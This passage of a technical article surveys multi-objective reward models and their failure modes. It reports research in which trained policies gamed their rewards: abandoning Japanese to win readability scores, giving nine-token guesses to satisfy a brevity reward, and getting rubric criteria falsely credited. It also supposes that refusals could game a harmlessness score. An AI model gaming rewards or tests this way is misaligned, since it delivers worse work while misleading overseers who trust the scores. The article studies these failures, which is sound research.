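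SMORM's overall score produced higher gold scores than every rival method in both tests, and did about as well as averaging the two heads. The rivals' results also show that adding a single score may help little. ODIN, a 2024 method that learns separate scores for quality and length, raised the gold score slightly in best-of-n but lowered it in PPO, so length wasn't the only flaw the policy could exploit. Training an overall model and an attribute model separately and combining their outputs did worse in best-of-n than the overall model alone, because the attribute model was so weak.

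The researchers then used SMORM's attribute head to score the policies' responses. Training with an ordinary single-score model raised the scores for complexity and verbosity but lowered those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Separate scores are meant to allow this kind of diagnosis. Training with SMORM raised all five scores. However, the attribute head is part of the same model that supplied the reward in that case, and a higher verbosity score isn't an improvement in itself.

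These tests are good evidence that SMORM made small reward models harder to exploit, but the effect may be smaller for better reward models. With 7-billion-parameter reward models and unfamiliar prompts, the single-score model showed no clear reward hacking, although SMORM still got higher gold scores. The usual drift penalty might also have protected the weaker methods.

The gold scorer is a fairly small single-score model, so it may share flaws with the models it judges. As another check, GPT-4o compared responses to 500 prompts, and the policy trained with SMORM won 75.7% of comparisons against the policy trained with the single-score model and lost 23.8%. GPT-4o's instructions included level of detail as a factor to consider, which could favour longer responses. Neither the gold scorer nor GPT-4o scored harmlessness separately.

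### How much of the benchmark gain comes from joint training?

On RewardBench, SMORM's attribute scores did much better than those of a model trained only on grades. This table uses the average of the attribute scores as the reward:

| Base model | Preference pairs and grades | Grades only | SMORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
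| Mistral 7B | 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The first baseline is hardly better than guessing, so it was easy to beat. SMORM was also trained on preference pairs that weren't used to train the baselines, so the table combines the effects of joint training and more data. In the last row, accuracy on the Safety section rose from 54.3% to 83.6%. The preference pairs probably account for most of that gain, because HelpSteer2 doesn't grade harmlessness.

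A smaller experiment separates the two effects better. The researchers made preference pairs from the existing grades and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on both the pairs and the grades. The attribute scores rose from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. Joint training therefore seems to help even without new labels, though both baselines were again close to chance.

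The attribute grades also raised the overall score, from 68.5 to 77.8 with Mistral 7B and 40,000 pairs. But GRM, a method that trains the reward model to generate text as well as score it, reached 76.4 without attribute grades, so most of the improvement was possible without named attributes.

### Does a verbosity score measure verbosity?

The SMORM paper also reports how its attribute scores behaved on RM-Bench, where the more detailed response is the correct one in easy pairs and the wrong one in hard pairs. Subtracting the wrong response's verbosity score from the correct response's should therefore give a positive number on easy pairs and a negative number on hard ones. These are the reported averages:

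| Pairs | Expected sign | Grades only | SMORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Positive | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Normal | Near zero | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Hard | Negative | 0.05 | 0.33 |

The verbosity score from the model trained only on grades barely changed with length. SMORM's changed more, but with the wrong sign both times. The researchers may have reversed the verbosity score in this analysis, since they discuss length as a penalty, although SMORM's complexity scores have the expected signs. If they didn't, the verbosity head learned something close to the opposite of verbosity, and a developer who subtracted its score to discourage padding would reward padding instead.

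Developers can catch such a mistake only by testing each score on responses whose length or harmfulness they already know. Verbosity is easy to check by counting words, but harmlessness has no similar measure, so a wrong harmlessness score could go unnoticed for longer.

A score's name may also cover several different things. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) finds the directions along which preference data vary most, without naming them in advance, and then fits a separate set of weights on those directions for each section of RewardBench. The weights for the Chat section fell mainly on the first few directions, while those for Safety were spread fairly evenly over many. The model was small, but the result suggests that a single harmlessness score may combine many distinctions that a developer would want to see separately.

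### Looking inside ArmoRM

Even if a score has an accurate name, the model may not have a separate mechanism for computing it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared ArmoRM with a Skywork model that returns one score. Both have 32 layers with an attention part and a feed-forward part, which makes 64 components. Each component adds its output $u_j$ to the running total that becomes the final hidden state, so the score splits into one contribution per component:

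$$r = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{64} w \cdot u_j + b$$

Here *w* is the head's list of weights, $h_0$ is the model's initial representation of the text and *b* is a constant.

Nadaf sorted about 700 RewardBench pairs into groups for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and listed the ten components that contributed most in each group. Pairs of lists shared nine or ten components for Skywork and six to eight for ArmoRM. The average overlap, measured as the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.879 for Skywork and between 0.50 and 0.58 for ArmoRM, depending on the group.

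Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM uses different components for different qualities. The results support only a weaker claim, because any two lists shared most of their components. The four groups are also sets of test pairs, not ArmoRM's own objectives, and by default the software treats ArmoRM's score as the average of its 19 heads. The lists could differ because a dangerous request is a different kind of text from a homework question, even if the safety and helpfulness heads rely on the same components.

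A large contribution is also poor evidence that a component matters. Nadaf tested this by replacing each component's activations on the better response with those from the worse response and measuring how much the score changed. The rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of replacing it averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork comparison, the last feed-forward part contributed 5.60 to the score difference, but replacing it barely changed the score. Replacing the first feed-forward part changed the score by 30.31, probably because every later layer depends on it. The test used only one pair of responses for each of three qualities, but it gives no reason to treat the lists of contributions as explanations.

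These methods are unsettled, and two tests gave conflicting results on whether Skywork rewards verbosity. Adding a "verbosity" direction to Skywork's hidden state raised its score, which suggests that the model rewards length. But in a direct test on three pairs, Skywork gave the longer versions lower scores. ArmoRM showed almost no preference in either test.

This comparison therefore doesn't show that ArmoRM's named objectives match distinct internal mechanisms. The names describe the labels each head learned to predict, and a developer can check those predictions without knowing how the model makes them.

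### What one number per quality leaves out

Suppose four people rate two responses for helpfulness. All four give the first a 2, but they give the second 0, 0, 4 and 4. A perfect helpfulness head trained on the averages would give both responses a 2, so a developer couldn't tell from the scores that people disagreed about the second one.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that such disagreement is common. In HelpSteer2's repeated ratings, 43% of responses had helpfulness grades at least two points apart, and 24% had both low and high grades. In another dataset, MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on helpfulness in 43% of examples. They agreed completely on harmlessness in 87%, perhaps because many of the responses had nothing to do with harm.

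This reward model keeps ArmoRM's 19 objectives and frozen language model but replaces the heads with a small diffusion network. The network starts with random noise and removes it step by step until it has a score for each objective. Different starting noise can give different scores, so 32 runs produce a spread instead of one number.

The spread resembled people's ratings more closely than a single prediction did. For helpfulness, its average distance from the human distribution was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a single number. The model's scores also formed separate clusters more often when people disagreed. They did so for 63% of responses with both low and high grades, but also for 38% of those whose graders nearly agreed, so clusters alone are an unreliable sign of disagreement. In one example from the paper, 100 scores drawn for the same response fell into several groups, while ArmoRM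 gave the same number every time. This is only one response, and ArmoRM would give a single number for any response.

The spread was most useful for deciding when not to trust the scorer. Setting aside the 30% of decisions with the most uncertainty raised accuracy on RMB's harmlessness lists from 61.2% to 68.2%. A developer could have people judge those cases. When the model had to rank every response, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from its average score raised accuracy on lists of three by only 0.3 points.

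### Policies still find the easiest reward

With several rewards, training can also improve one and neglect the others. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, the readability score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing in Japanese, and one English sentence scored 0.99 for Japanese readability.

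Both scores were available throughout, so anyone watching them could have seen the problem. But the readability score varied more between responses, which gave it more influence on the total. Ichihara and colleagues fixed this by normalising the rewards separately before adding them, as GDPO also does. Accuracy then ended at 0.66 and readability at 0.69.

That remedy failed in a later test. Li and colleagues, who proposed choosing one reward as an anchor, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers and another for responses under 200 tokens. Such a reward might seem a natural cure for verbosity. These are the results for several ways of combining the two:

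| Training reward | Problems solved in four tries | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Separate normalisation | 21.7% | 9 |
| A changing multiplier | 22.2% | 9 |
| Reward only if correct and short | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

In most of these runs, the policy learned to give a bare guess. Both rewards were automatic checks that worked as designed, so the failure came from how the training combined them. Requiring both goals, which is the same as multiplying two pass/fail scores, also failed because a long correct solution earned nothing, while a short guess was occasionally right. With correctness as the anchor, a long correct solution earned half the reward, a short correct one earned all of it, and a wrong one earned nothing.

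A refusal could exploit a harmlessness score as the nine-token guess exploited the brevity score, although Li and colleagues didn't test this. OpenAI's reward, which multiplies helpfulness and safety scores, might avoid this problem because the scores are graded, so a partly helpful response can still earn some reward. In Meta's study of user feedback, adding a third score similarly hurt the other two.

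### Many criteria can be gamed as well

A rubric divides quality much more finely than two or three scores do, but it doesn't prevent gaming either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. A language model graded each response on a list of criteria written for that question. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied, and the researchers counted a criterion as falsely satisfied if all three models rejected it.

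With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, false successes rose from 39% to 65% of new successes on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. For example, they often counted a requirement as met when the answer met only part of it. A grader making this mistake would credit the full paracetamol answer with "gives the maximum dose and warns about cold remedies" when it gives only the dose.

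Even with the stronger grader, there was still a problem with the criteria. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The policy's responses had become more complete, but less factually accurate, less concise and worse overall. Many criteria reward a response for mentioning something, and few penalise it for adding something wrong or unnecessary. The long list of named criteria had therefore made responses more verbose, a problem that separate scores should help to prevent.

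Other researchers have changed the criteria instead of the grader. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric but ignore a random 30% to 50% of it at each step, so the policy can't rely on any one criterion. On science questions, a stronger judge gave an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with dropout an average score of 57.4 late in training, compared with 50.4 without dropout. By the end, the policy's score had still fallen 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

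Dropping the only criterion about harm carries the same risk as a gate that drops the harmful-content dimension, so a developer might want to exempt such criteria from dropout. Dropout also failed when Li and colleagues tried it with three rewards, for correctness, brevity and negative answers. The policy exploited both easy rewards and lost much of its accuracy. The anchor rule kept accuracy much higher.
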